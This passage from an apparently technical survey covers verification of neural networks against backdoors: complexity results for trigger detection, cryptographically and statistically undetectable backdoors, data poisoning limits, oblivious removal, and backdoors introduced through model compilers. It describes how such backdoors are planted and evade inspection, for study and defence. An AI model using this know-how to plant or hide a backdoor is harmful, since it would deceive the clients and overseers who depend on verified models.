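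Vibecheck, which came second, scored within 3% of the winner. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Good verifiers evidently take much less work to build now, which could help with missing operators and slow code but does not remove the need to split cases.

### Could proofs be built up block by block?

Childress and colleagues propose block-by-block proofs that rely on assume-guarantee reasoning. The verifier shows that the first block's outputs always lie in some set, and then assumes only this when it analyses the second block. No single proof has to cover the whole network, so the work might grow in proportion to the number of blocks.

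The bump function illustrates this difficulty. Suppose the network is divided so that the first block computes the three ReLU outputs, $p$, $q$ and $r$, and the second computes $p - 2q + r$. If the first block guarantees only that $p$ is between 0 and 4, $q$ between 0 and 3, and $r$ between 0 and 2, the best upper bound provable for the second block's output is the interval bound of 6, because these ranges don't capture how the three numbers are related.

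A better guarantee repairs this. For every $t$, it is also true that $p - q \le 1$ and $q - r \ge 0$. Since

$$p - 2q + r = (p - q) - (q - r),$$

the second block can now conclude that the result is at most 1, which is exact. So the method can work, but someone has to find the right facts to pass between the blocks. In conventional engineering, the designers of a component write down what it guarantees. Nobody writes this down for the hidden layers of a trained network, and a large transformer passes thousands of numbers for each token from one layer to the next.

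The label rules of the Batch Isolation Checker avoid this difficulty. They also build up a proof step by step, but only a short label has to pass from one operator to the next. No comparably simple label is known for "contains no trigger".

Childress and colleagues argue that partial proofs could still stop many backdoors whose parts are spread over the network. They report no experiment, and the claim seems doubtful because a proof about some blocks places no limit on what the others do. They also suggest running verifiers on large computer clusters, but in the worst case each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so a thousand machines allow only about ten more levels.

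The developers of NeuralSAT have published a paper on assume-guarantee verification of neural networks and, in September 2026, a preprint on verifying GPT models. Ladner and colleagues cite both. Even if this work succeeded completely, it would solve only the problem of scale. A block-by-block proof that $f$ stays positive near (0.5, 0.2) would still miss the trigger at (0.5, 1).

### Checking the whole input range

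A proof that covers every valid input cannot miss a trigger in this way. Such proofs exist, and the benchmark on control systems requires the verifier to prove two properties for every state the system can be in, not just for states near known examples. This is feasible because the networks are small, at most six inputs vary, and engineers can state what must hold everywhere, but none of these conditions holds for image classifiers or language models.

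The same approach may work for a single suspicious branch in a large model. If a comparison with the reference graph reveals unexplained nodes, the owner can extract them and analyse them separately. In the six-node file, the added branch fires when $x_1$ equals 7. If valid inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the server rejects all others, a one-line proof shows that the branch can never fire. If 7 is a valid input, the solver returns it as the trigger.

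This should often be practical for backdoors like those that Bober-Irizar and colleagues and Langford and colleagues built, because their trigger detectors are short and read values that the attacker can interpret before training. It does not help with a backdoor stored in the weights, which has no separate branch to cut out. A short branch can also be hard to verify. The networks in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark encode logical puzzles, and a verifier must solve the puzzle to decide whether the output ever reaches a certain value. An attacker could build a trigger detector the same way.

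## How hard is it, in principle, to rule out a backdoor?

Better software would let verifiers handle larger networks, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, suggests that no method can answer exact questions about arbitrary networks quickly every time. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no efficient inspection can find, provided that certain widely believed assumptions hold. These results do not rule out fast proofs about particular models, or defences that remove a backdoor without finding it.

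### "There is" and "for every"

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Whether a verification question is likely to be tractable depends largely on its quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every".

The question "Does any input in the unit square make the small network output more than 2.9?" is in the class NP. Someone can prove a yes by presenting the input (1, 0), which anyone can check by running the network. The question "Is the output at most 3 for every input in the unit square?" is in the class co-NP. A single counterexample would prove a no, but for large networks there is no known way to give a short proof of every yes.

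The backdoor question is whether there is a trigger such that, for every input carrying it, the model gives the attacker's answer. Even if someone presents the trigger, checking it means considering every input that carries it. Questions of this form belong to $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves a complete problem for any of these classes, but nobody has proved this.

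Wurm sorted security questions about neural networks in this way. These are the main results for ReLU networks:

| Question | Form | Complete for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the network produce an unsafe output? | There is an input | NP |
| Do two networks always agree? Is the output independent of the secret data? | For every input | co-NP |
| Does some trigger from a finite set work on every input? | There is a trigger such that for every input | $\Sigma_2^P$ |
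| Can changes to the weights, within given limits, produce an unsafe output? | There are weights and an input | The existential theory of the reals |

Part of the classification follows from a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. If the weights of a ReLU network are fixed, linear equations and inequalities can describe the whole network, so a question about its inputs becomes a statement about adding real numbers. Sontag showed that the number of switches between "for all" and "there exists" in such a statement determines how hard it can be to decide whether the statement is true.

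Wurm's paper is a single-author preprint dated 25 September 2026. He writes that he used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to propose some of the definitions and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof himself. The result on unsafe outputs comes from earlier work by other researchers. The results on triggers and weights are new, and other specialists have had little time to check them.

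### A logic puzzle inside a network

To show that a question is hard, Wurm turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose $a$ and $b$ can each be true or false, and the puzzle has three requirements: "$a$ or $b$", "not $a$" and "not $b$". No choice satisfies all three. Wurm's construction gives a ReLU network $M$ that reads 1 as true and 0 as false, and outputs the number of requirements satisfied. For this puzzle $M$ never exceeds 2, and inputs other than 0 and 1 can't raise it any further. The network

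$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(M - 2)$$

therefore always outputs 0.

If we drop "not $b$", the puzzle has the solution $a$ false and $b$ true. The corresponding network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(M-1)$, outputs 1 for this solution. A verifier that could always decide whether such a network outputs 0 for every input could therefore decide whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution. With 300 variables there are $2^{300}$ combinations, and no known method is fast on every puzzle.

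The same construction shows that exact non-interference is hard to decide. If the inputs of $g$ are secret, its output reveals something about them only if the puzzle has a solution. Deciding exact non-interference is also no harder than deciding whether two networks always agree, because the two-copy comparison described earlier reduces the first problem to the second.

### Searching for a trigger

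In Wurm's version of the backdoor question, the verifier knows the trigger's position and the attacker's target label. Each part of the trigger takes one of finitely many values, like the brightness levels of a pixel. The verifier has to decide whether some combination of these values produces the target label on every permitted input.

A defender with a perfect robustness verifier could call it once for every possible trigger. For a greyscale stamp of nine pixels, that would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ calls. Wurm's result implies that no scheme can always find the answer with a polynomial number of calls, unless such schemes can also solve every problem in the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Pham and Sun's method avoids this limit because it is incomplete and may return "unknown".

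The proof depends on the trigger taking its values from a finite set. In the puzzle network, setting $a$ to ½ makes both "$a$" and "not $a$" count as false. If a trigger could contain ½, an attacker could avoid choosing between true and false, and a network with no valid trigger could appear to have one. It is still unknown whether the problem is equally hard when triggers can take any real value.

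Wurm suggests that this may explain why some detection tools reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, since these tools search over continuous values. The explanation seems more plausible for text than for images. There are no valid inputs between one text token and the next, whereas images have 256 brightness levels, so one is always close to any value the search might produce. Universal adversarial perturbations, which Pham and Sun suspected in their own experiment, probably account for many of the image cases.

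### When the weights can vary

The verifier may also have to consider changes to the weights, such as those caused by memory errors. In the small network, $2x_1$ is linear because the 2 is fixed. If the weight is an unknown $w$, the term becomes $w x_1$, a product of two unknowns, and methods for linear equations no longer apply. Each further layer can multiply these terms by more unknown weights, so a deep network can contain products of many unknowns.

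Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w$ twice, so that the input 1 gives the output $w^2$. If $w$ can be anything between 1 and 2, the output can be exactly 2, but only if $w = \sqrt{2}$, which no fraction or finite decimal expresses exactly. The usual short proof for an NP question, which is to write down a solution and check it, therefore no longer works. One can still describe $\sqrt{2}$ as the positive solution of $w^2 = 2$, but a solution to a large system of such equations may have no short description that anyone can check quickly.

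The existential theory of the reals is the class of problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Its complete problems are at least as hard as those of NP, and nobody knows whether they are harder. Wurm shows that verification with uncertain weights reaches this level of difficulty even in networks without ReLUs, where the usual verification questions can all be solved in polynomial time. Limiting the weights to very narrow ranges does not make the problem easier. Wurm's proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do, and he leaves open what happens if each weight is used only once or if only one weight can change.

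Mixed-integer programming therefore cannot handle weight changes just by treating the weights as extra variables. Wurm's result also rules out any equivalent mixed-integer program of manageable size, unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP.

### Exact and conservative checks

A completeness result concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and others may be easy. Three of the tools at VNN-COMP 2026, for example, solved every ACAS Xu instance, although verification is NP-hard in general. Wurm notes that some networks may be easy for the trigger problem too. However, a 2026 preprint by Mojtaba Soltanalian, which Wurm cites, shows that adding random noise to the weights does not make exact verification of ReLU networks easy, so the hard networks are not just rare exceptions.

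The attacker may choose the network, and can choose one that is hard to verify. The defender can respond by checking an easier property. Exact non-interference is co-NP-complete, but the Batch Isolation Checker, which follows labels for users' data through a model's graph, finished in less than 30 minutes on large models. It avoids the harder problem by being conservative. It certifies a model only if no user's data enters the calculation of another user's output, so it may reject some safe models.

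Suppose an attacker feeds user 2's data into the puzzle network $g$ and adds the result to user 1's answer. If the puzzle has no solution, $g$ is always 0 and nothing leaks. An exact verifier has to determine whether the puzzle has a solution before it can accept or reject the model. The label checker rejects the model whether or not there is a solution, because user 2's label reaches user 1's output, so making the puzzle harder doesn't help the attacker.

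This works because a legitimate model doesn't need to mix data from different users, so developers can usually avoid the graphs that the checker wrongly rejects. An equally simple rule against triggers is hard to find, because every part of a user's input is supposed to influence that user's answer. A rule that rejected any influence from the pixels under a possible trigger would reject nearly every useful image classifier. A conservative check for triggers therefore needs bounds on what the network computes, so that it can distinguish harmful influence from useful influence.

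### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a dishonest company could train a model for a client and hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection. In their example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

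They define "undetectable" by comparing two training procedures, an honest one and one that adds a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model noticeably better than by guessing. They proved this for three cases:

| What the inspector has | Models covered | What must be hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ability to run the model | Any classifier | Forging digital signatures |
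| The full model and its training data | Models that use random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| The full model and its training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a large random network |

Random Fourier features are a technique in which a fixed random layer transforms the data, and training adjusts only what comes after it.

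The construction for arbitrary classifiers adds a component that checks digital signatures. Someone who can only run the model won't discover this component, but comparing the model's graph with a clean reference should reveal the extra operations. In the other two constructions, the company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers it uses. The graph is the one the client ordered, so comparing graphs can't reveal the backdoor, and neither can any efficient test of the weights.

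Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose an honest training method produces robust models, and an undetectable backdoored version produces models that the company training them can fool with a small change to any input. A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored models as robust, because they aren't. If it is also fast, it must answer "unknown" for all but a negligible share of the honest models too, even though they are robust, because certifying more of them would make the backdoor detectable.

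The same argument can also help the defender. If a fast, sound verifier certifies most of the models that some training method produces, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor that violates the certified property in those models. This is a reason to choose training methods that produce easily verified models, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

The constructions that withstand inspection of the full model cover only simple kinds of network. Ankur Moitra, a researcher at MIT, hoped the work would lead to results for deeper models, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to larger classes of model, using a cryptographic method for making programs unintelligible. That method is currently far too slow for practical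 use. The approach also requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits, which a client could refuse to accept.

### Why neither kind of result implies the other

The worst-case results don't imply the cryptographic result. A problem can have some very hard instances even if all the instances an attacker knows how to produce are easy. To plant an undetectable backdoor, an attacker needs a method of generating networks that are nearly always hard to distinguish from honest ones, and a completeness proof doesn't provide such a method.

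The cryptographic result doesn't imply the worst-case results either. It concerns a few specific constructions and depends on unproven assumptions, whereas Wurm's classification needs no such assumptions. If someone proved that every NP problem has a fast solution, the cryptographic backdoors would become detectable. Wurm's classification would still be correct, but it would no longer mean that the problems are hard.

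Wurm also asks about a different kind of backdoor, in which a trigger replaces part of the input and forces one answer, whatever the rest contains. In the 2022 constructions, a slight change to the input alters the classifier's answer. The construction based on signatures calculates a different change for each input, while the other two add the same secret pattern to any input. A verifier with unlimited time could find inputs that fool the bank's classifier, but this would not show that the company had planted a backdoor, because ordinary classifiers have such inputs too.

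### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes backdoors that remain hidden even from an inspector with the full model and unlimited computing power. Unusually, these backdoors let the model's creator make a large change to any input while leaving the output almost the same, rather than flip the answer with a tiny change. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an attacker could use such inputs to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems.

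The first layer of the network must be random and untrained, and compress $n$ input numbers into a smaller set of $m$ numbers. The creator chooses a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, and draws the random layer so that it nearly cancels this pattern. Adding the pattern to an input then barely changes anything in the later layers. Finding such a pattern afterwards means choosing plus and minus signs for a long list of numbers so that the total is almost zero, with the same signs working for many lists at once. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no polynomial-time method finds a pattern anywhere near as good.

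Inspection may still reveal a little about an "undetectable" backdoor. For any test, the probabilities of flagging a backdoored model and an honest one differ by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses $n = 10{,}000$ numbers into $m = 100$, this limit is about 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest models could flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones. The limit shrinks as the compression increases.

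Honest models of this kind almost certainly contain such patterns too, but nobody knows what they are. Honest and backdoored models would both fail a specification that forbade them. The creator's advantage comes from knowing the pattern, and a proof about the function the network computes cannot show what its creator knows. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that creators could also use the same secret legitimately, to prove that they trained a model.

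The result holds only if, after the first layer, the network does not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. An ordinary ReLU layer generally fails this condition because it turns all negative numbers into 0, but a variant called leaky ReLU can meet it. The first layer must also be untrained, which usually rules out language models. Bogdanov and colleagues tested a proof of concept on small pictures of clothing.

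Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the 2022 constructions. In the version with random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage even though it is undetectable.

### Backdoors planted only through training data

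Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If the model learns the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with a simple key as the number of examples grew, but neither did better than chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard.

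However, Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of real triggers, and finding them may be the hardest part. The theorem doesn't cover how to detect a backdoor in the first place. It also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training, so it doesn't contradict the results of 2022 and July 2026. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against a branch added to the graph.

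### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can be impossible, a defender might try to make the backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to do this in the 2022 paper. In one, the client demands a proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure correctly. To rule out the backdoors hidden in random numbers, the proof would also have to cover those numbers, or the client would have to supply them. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself, and it only helps clients who can specify the whole procedure and need the company only for its computing power.

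The client could also train the delivered model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this. Another option is to add random noise to several copies of each input and combine the model's answers, to try to disrupt the attacker's small change. The client then needs to know how large that change can be. An attacker who knows about the noise can make a larger change, and resisting it may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

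*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that, for some tasks, provably remove backdoors without having to detect them. The methods use an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

As a simplified example, suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 and give the remainder after division by 101. For the input 5, it should return 15, but a backdoor makes it return 77. The defender knows that the correct rule is multiplication by some fixed number, but not which number. To get the answer for 5, the defender picks a random number $r$ from 0 to 100 and computes

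$$f(5 + r) - f(r),$$

taking remainders throughout. With $r = 40$, the model returns 34 for 45 and 19 for 40, and the difference is 15. The result is wrong only if $r$ is 0 or 5, because only then does the defender ask the model about 5 itself. The other 99 choices give the correct answer, so repeating the process a few times and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The defender queries the model without inspecting it or checking it for a backdoor. Each query, taken alone, is a random input, so a model that is accurate on average will usually give the correct output. This is an advantage over adding noise, which keeps every query close to the original input, where an attacker could have corrupted all the outputs.

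The 2024 paper gives methods for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no functions that include shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues also require a useful method to use fewer resources than training a new model, which rules out trivial cases like the example above. Their methods guarantee that the corrected answers will be accurate on average, though not for every input, and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

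These methods work without trusting the model, but they rely on an assumption about the task, and the paper shows that no such method can work for every task. Nobody knows a comparable mathematical rule for recognising objects in photographs or writing text. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for practical models.

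## Does a proof about the source model hold for the compiled model?

A verifier analyses the model described in a graph file, but a chip runs machine code compiled from that file. A proof about the file holds for the machine code only if the compiler preserved the proven property. Deep-learning compilers usually preserve a model's answers on ordinary inputs, but the common ones don't formally guarantee this for every input, and an attacker can exploit that even without tampering with the compiler.

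### What a compiler does to a small graph

Suppose the developer of the small network subtracts 0.5 from both inputs before the first operation and multiplies the result by 10 at the end:

```
Input:      x  (two numbers)
Constants:  m = (0.5, 0.5),  a = (2, -1),  c = 1,  k = 10

u = Sub(x, m)
r = MatMul(u, a)
s = Add(r, c)
y = Relu(s)
z = Mul(y, k)

Output:     z
```

On the input (1, 0), $u$ is (0.5, −0.5), $s$ is 2.5 and the output is 25.

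*Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) describes three stages that compilers for ONNX files typically share. The compiler checks that the file is valid, rewrites the graph through one or more intermediate representations, and generates code for the chip. For this graph, the rewriting might go as follows:

1. **Remove the subtraction.** Since $(x - m)\cdot a + c = x\cdot a + (c - m\cdot a)$, and the compiler knows $m$, $a$ and $c$ in advance, it can drop the Sub node and change the constant from 1 to 0.5.
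2. **Reorder the multiplication.** Since $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10s)$, the compiler can multiply before the ReLU instead of after it. It then merges the 10 into the weights, which become (20, −10), and into the constant, which becomes 5.
3. **Fuse the operations.** The compiler combines the remaining MatMul, Add and Relu into one kernel, a routine that the chip runs in one go. Intermediate results then stay in fast memory on the chip instead of travelling to main memory and back.

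The compiled model has one operation, which computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(20x_1 - 10x_2 + 5).$$

The compiled model still returns 25 on (1, 0), but it has one node instead of five and none of the original constants. Comparing it with an approved graph would therefore not show whether the compiler had translated the model faithfully.

The reordering step is correct only if $k$ is not negative. If $k$ were −10, the original graph would return −25 on the input (1, 0), while the reordered one would return $\mathrm{ReLU}(-25) = 0$. A compiler that failed to check the sign would produce a program that runs without an error message but returns wrong answers.

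### When a certificate carries over

Let $f$ be the function the source model computes and $g$ the function the compiled model computes. If $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input, then everything proved about $f$ is also true of $g$. Optimising compilers rarely achieve this, because they reorder operations, and in finite-precision arithmetic the order can affect the result.

Suppose instead that the two outputs never differ by more than some small number $\varepsilon$. For inputs in the unit square, the source model above never exceeds 25, so the compiled model never exceeds $25 + \varepsilon$. An owner who needs a firm limit on the compiled model can prove a limit lower by $\varepsilon$ for the source. A proof that a classifier always picks a certain label also holds for the compiled model if that label's score in the source model always exceeds every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$.

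Non-interference is less robust. Even if user 1's output in the source model does not depend on user 2, user 1's output in the compiled model could change by up to $2\varepsilon$ when user 2's request changes. Exact non-interference then fails, although the leak may be too small to exploit.

Even a compiler that preserves every output can break a security property. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on ordinary software in which correct optimisations violated security guarantees that programmers had built into the source code. For instance, an optimisation might make the running time depend on secret data.

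### Bugs in a production compiler

Compilers introduce errors even when no one attacks them. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's efforts to find errors in XLA, the compiler that prepares models for its TPU chips. XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, and a full run executes them more than a million times across different kinds of hardware. The team still found and fixed more than 142 further bugs, and had another 103 fixes under review. Most of the bugs caused wrong results without any warning.

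In one case, a program wrote a value to position 5 of a 300-entry array. The compiled version also overwrote position 261, because it numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values. In another case, a compiler update made a customer's evaluation metrics fall by a factor of 100.

A third bug shows why a proof about the optimised graph may not be enough. The program calculated rounding error by rounding each number to 16 bits and subtracting the result from the original. The optimised graph was correct, but the compiler skipped the rounding when it turned the fused kernel into machine code, so the computed error was 0 for all 131,072 numbers. Splitting the kernel to inspect the intermediate values made the bug disappear, because the split forced the compiler to round them.

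Cano and colleagues found 43% of the defects in the compiler's lowest layer, which maps operations onto the chip's registers and memory, and another 25% in the part that simplifies and rewrites graphs. These shares partly reflect where the team looked, but they suggest that a proof that stops at the graph leaves much of the risk uncovered. An attacker who knew of such a defect could design a model to exploit it.

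### A compromised compiler

A malicious compiler can add hidden behaviour that is absent from the training data, the weights and the source graph. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified version of TVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The compiled models gave the attacker's answer every time an input contained the trigger, and their accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

They describe three ways this could reach a user. The user might download a model that someone else has already compiled, or install a compiler without checking how it was built. An attacker might also contribute code to a legitimate compiler, for example to support a new chip.

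The image trigger had 300 bits of entropy, so even a tester who knew its general form would have about one chance in $2 \times 10^{90}$ of guessing it. The text trigger had only 22 bits. It did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but a determined defender who knew its form could try all of the roughly four million possibilities.

Inspecting the compiled program is difficult too. In one language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, as reconstructed by a reverse-engineering tool. Clifford and colleagues think finding the backdoor this way is impractical in general but possible for someone who knows the exact attack.

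They also considered several other defences:

- A cryptographic signature shows that a model came from someone with the right key, but that person's compiler may be compromised.
- Auditing the compiler's source code can work if the malicious code is there. It requires reading line by line, because the code contains no ordinary programming error for an automatic tool to flag.
- Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that should not affect its answers and looks for differences. It finds bugs, but every version would contain the same dormant backdoor.
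- Compiling each layer separately stops the compiler from seeing both the model's input and its final output. An attacker could get round this by making each layer pass the trigger on to the next.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that the only real solution is provenance, meaning the ability to establish that the machine code performs the same computation as the original model. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

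### An honest compiler and a malicious model

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that an attacker can also use an official, unmodified compiler. They tested PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card.

Chen and colleagues first measured how closely these compilers preserve a model's outputs, using three ordinary image classifiers and 100 test images for each. Compilation changed the scores in all 18 combinations of classifier, compiler and hardware, but by less than a millionth, and it never changed the predicted labels. They call this observable decision equivalence, meaning that the compiled model makes the same decisions as the source model on the inputs tested. It is weaker than decision equivalence, which requires the same label on every possible input, and much weaker than strict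 equivalence, which requires the same scores.

Such a test covers only the inputs it was run on, so an owner who concludes from it that $\varepsilon$ is less than a millionth may be wrong. Someone who trains a model can choose its weights so that, when the trigger is present, a tiny rounding difference decides the answer. The model then behaves normally until compilation activates the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers with all three compilers and both kinds of hardware:

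| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger produces the attacker's label before compilation | About as often as by chance |
| Trigger produces the attacker's label after compilation | 96.6% to 100% of the time |
| Both versions agree on clean images | At least 99.9% of the time |

Four published backdoor detectors scored the uncompiled models similarly to clean models. A verifier that analysed only the source model could have correctly certified that the trigger had no effect on that model. The attack also worked with two other compilers and on two small language models.

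Fine-tuning the models before compiling them helped but did not remove the problem. On the three classifiers tested, it reduced the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for similar effects in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They searched for images on which a model's top two labels nearly tied, so that compilation could change which ranked first, and then reduced each image to the part responsible for the change. In 31 models, they found a pattern that changed the label at least 80% of the time, whatever filled the rest of the image.

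They call these patterns natural triggers, which makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The patterns were large, and the search started from a near tie between two labels. An attacker probably gains much less from them than from a planted backdoor. The experiment does show that popular models can fail decision equivalence even without tampering.

### What a formal proof could cover

Researchers have several ways of proving that compilation preserves a program's meaning. In the table below, a pass is one step in which the compiler transforms the program.

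| Method | What the proof establishes | What the owner must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved rewrite rules | Each rule gives an equivalent graph wherever it applies | The code that applies the rules, and all later stages |
| Translation validation | This compiled program matches this source | The checker, and its definitions of both languages |
| A certificate for each pass | This pass preserved the program's meaning | The certificate checker and the definitions |
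| A compiler proved correct once | Every program it compiles keeps its meaning | The definitions, the proof assistant, and the tools that built the compiler |

All four methods take the source model as given. If it already contains a backdoor, a perfect compiler will preserve that too.

### Proved rewrite rules

The reordering rule in the small example is easy to prove for real numbers. The claim is that, for every $s$ and every $k \ge 0$,

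$$k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(ks).$$

If $s$ is at least 0, then so is $ks$, and both sides equal $ks$. If $s$ is negative, $ks$ is at most 0, and both sides equal 0. Once someone has proved this, a compiler can use the rule in any model without a new proof, as long as it checks that $k \ge 0$.

Many rules are harder because they must work for arrays with any number of dimensions. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two graphs. Along each dimension of an array, one graph takes the first half and the other takes every second entry. Both then set an entry to zero if all of its position numbers, counting from 0, are at least 1.

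For the list (5, 6, 7, 8), the first graph takes (5, 6) and the second takes (5, 7). Both end up with (5, 0). Now take a table with the numbers 1 to 16 in four rows of four:

| | First row of the result | Second row of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half along each dimension | 1, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Every second entry along each dimension | 1, 3 | 9, 0 |

The rule is therefore correct for lists but wrong for tables. A proof or a test that covered only lists would have approved it.

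TensorRight can prove a rule for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. It uses the fact that a counterexample with many dimensions can be reduced to one with fewer, down to a limit. That limit is at most the number of conditions in the rule plus the number of pairs of places where the rule reads the same array. If a solver finds no counterexample up to the limit, none exists. For most of the rules that Arora and colleagues tested, checking the one-dimensional case was enough.

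TensorRight was applied to the 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, which runs on every program that XLA compiles. XLA's developers had relied on unit tests for these rules and sometimes restricted a rule because they were unsure of the general case. In a comment on one restriction, they wrote, "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved that a version of that rule without the restriction is correct.

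TensorRight proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in less than a second. Two earlier automatic systems could prove only 6 and 16, and only for arrays of particular sizes. TensorRight could not express the 29 rules that depend on how an array is laid out in memory, and it did not support some other operators.

These proofs cover Booleans, integers and real numbers, but not the rounding of floating-point numbers. They also apply to the rules as the researchers restated them in TensorRight's own language, so the XLA code that applies a rule could still contain an error. Proved rules alone do little to defend against a compromised compiler, because nothing forces the compiler to use only those rules.

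### Checking each compilation

Translation validation treats the compiler as untrusted and checks the output of each compilation. For the small example, a solver could search for an input $x$ with $f(x) \ne g(x)$. If the compiler had added a branch that returns 100 whenever $x_1$ equals 7, the solver could return (7, 0), for which the source model gives 145 and the compiled model gives 100.

The source model supplies the correct answer for every possible input, so a check of the compiled model can cover all inputs, including those far from any known example. People trying to rule out a hidden trigger usually don't have these answers.

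Wurm notes that deciding whether two arbitrary ReLU networks give the same output for every input is co-NP-complete, and the graphs are large. Cano and colleagues found that more than 40% of a sample of about 200,000 graphs that Google runs on its chips had over 10,000 nodes, even with each fused kernel counted as one node. A practical checker therefore has to use the fact that the compiler made the compiled graph from the source through a series of small changes.

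*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes several tools that compare graphs in this way. Aerify, Entangle and Scalify apply known rewrite rules to both graphs and keep a compact record of all the equivalent forms they find. If a tool finds a form that both graphs share, the graphs are equivalent. If it doesn't, they may still be equivalent, because the tool may lack the necessary rule. The tools also depend on the rules being correct, which a system like TensorRight could help check.

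TrainVerify (2025) addresses a related problem in training large language models. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide its calculations among many. In the small network, one chip could compute $2x_1$ and another $-x_2$, and the network would then add the two results and the constant 1. If both chips added the constant, the total would be too large by 1. TrainVerify takes the undivided model as the reference and proves that the divided calculation is mathematically equivalent. It handles very large models by working in stages and proving results for smaller arrays in place of the full-sized ones.

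None of this stops the attack that Chen and colleagues demonstrated. Their source and compiled models can be equivalent over the real numbers, so a checker that ignores rounding would approve the compilation. Requiring identical bits instead would reject almost every optimised model. The owner needs a proved limit on $\varepsilon$ for this model and this compilation, over every permitted input. Chen and colleagues point out that an existing validation method for MLIR, a framework for building compilers, supports only some passes and looks mainly for logical errors. They leave verifying rounding differences to future work.

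### Certificates and verified compilers

A compiler can make the checker's job easier by attaching a certificate, which states how the new values relate to the old ones. For the reordering step, the certificate could be "$t$ always equals $10s$", where $t$ is the new value that enters the ReLU. The checker then only has to confirm that $20x_1 - 10x_2 + 5$ is ten times $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, and that the rule for moving a positive factor past a ReLU applies. A malicious pass that added a hidden branch could not supply a valid certificate, because the outputs would differ whenever the branch fired.

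*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) combines such certificates with a proof about the compiler itself. Axon compiles programs in a simple Fortran-inspired language rather than neural networks. A machine-checked proof shows that its basic translation from source to assembly code (the readable form of machine code) is correct. The optimisation passes are unproved, but each must supply a certificate, which is checked by a checker that has its own proof. If the certificate fails, Axon discards the pass's changes.

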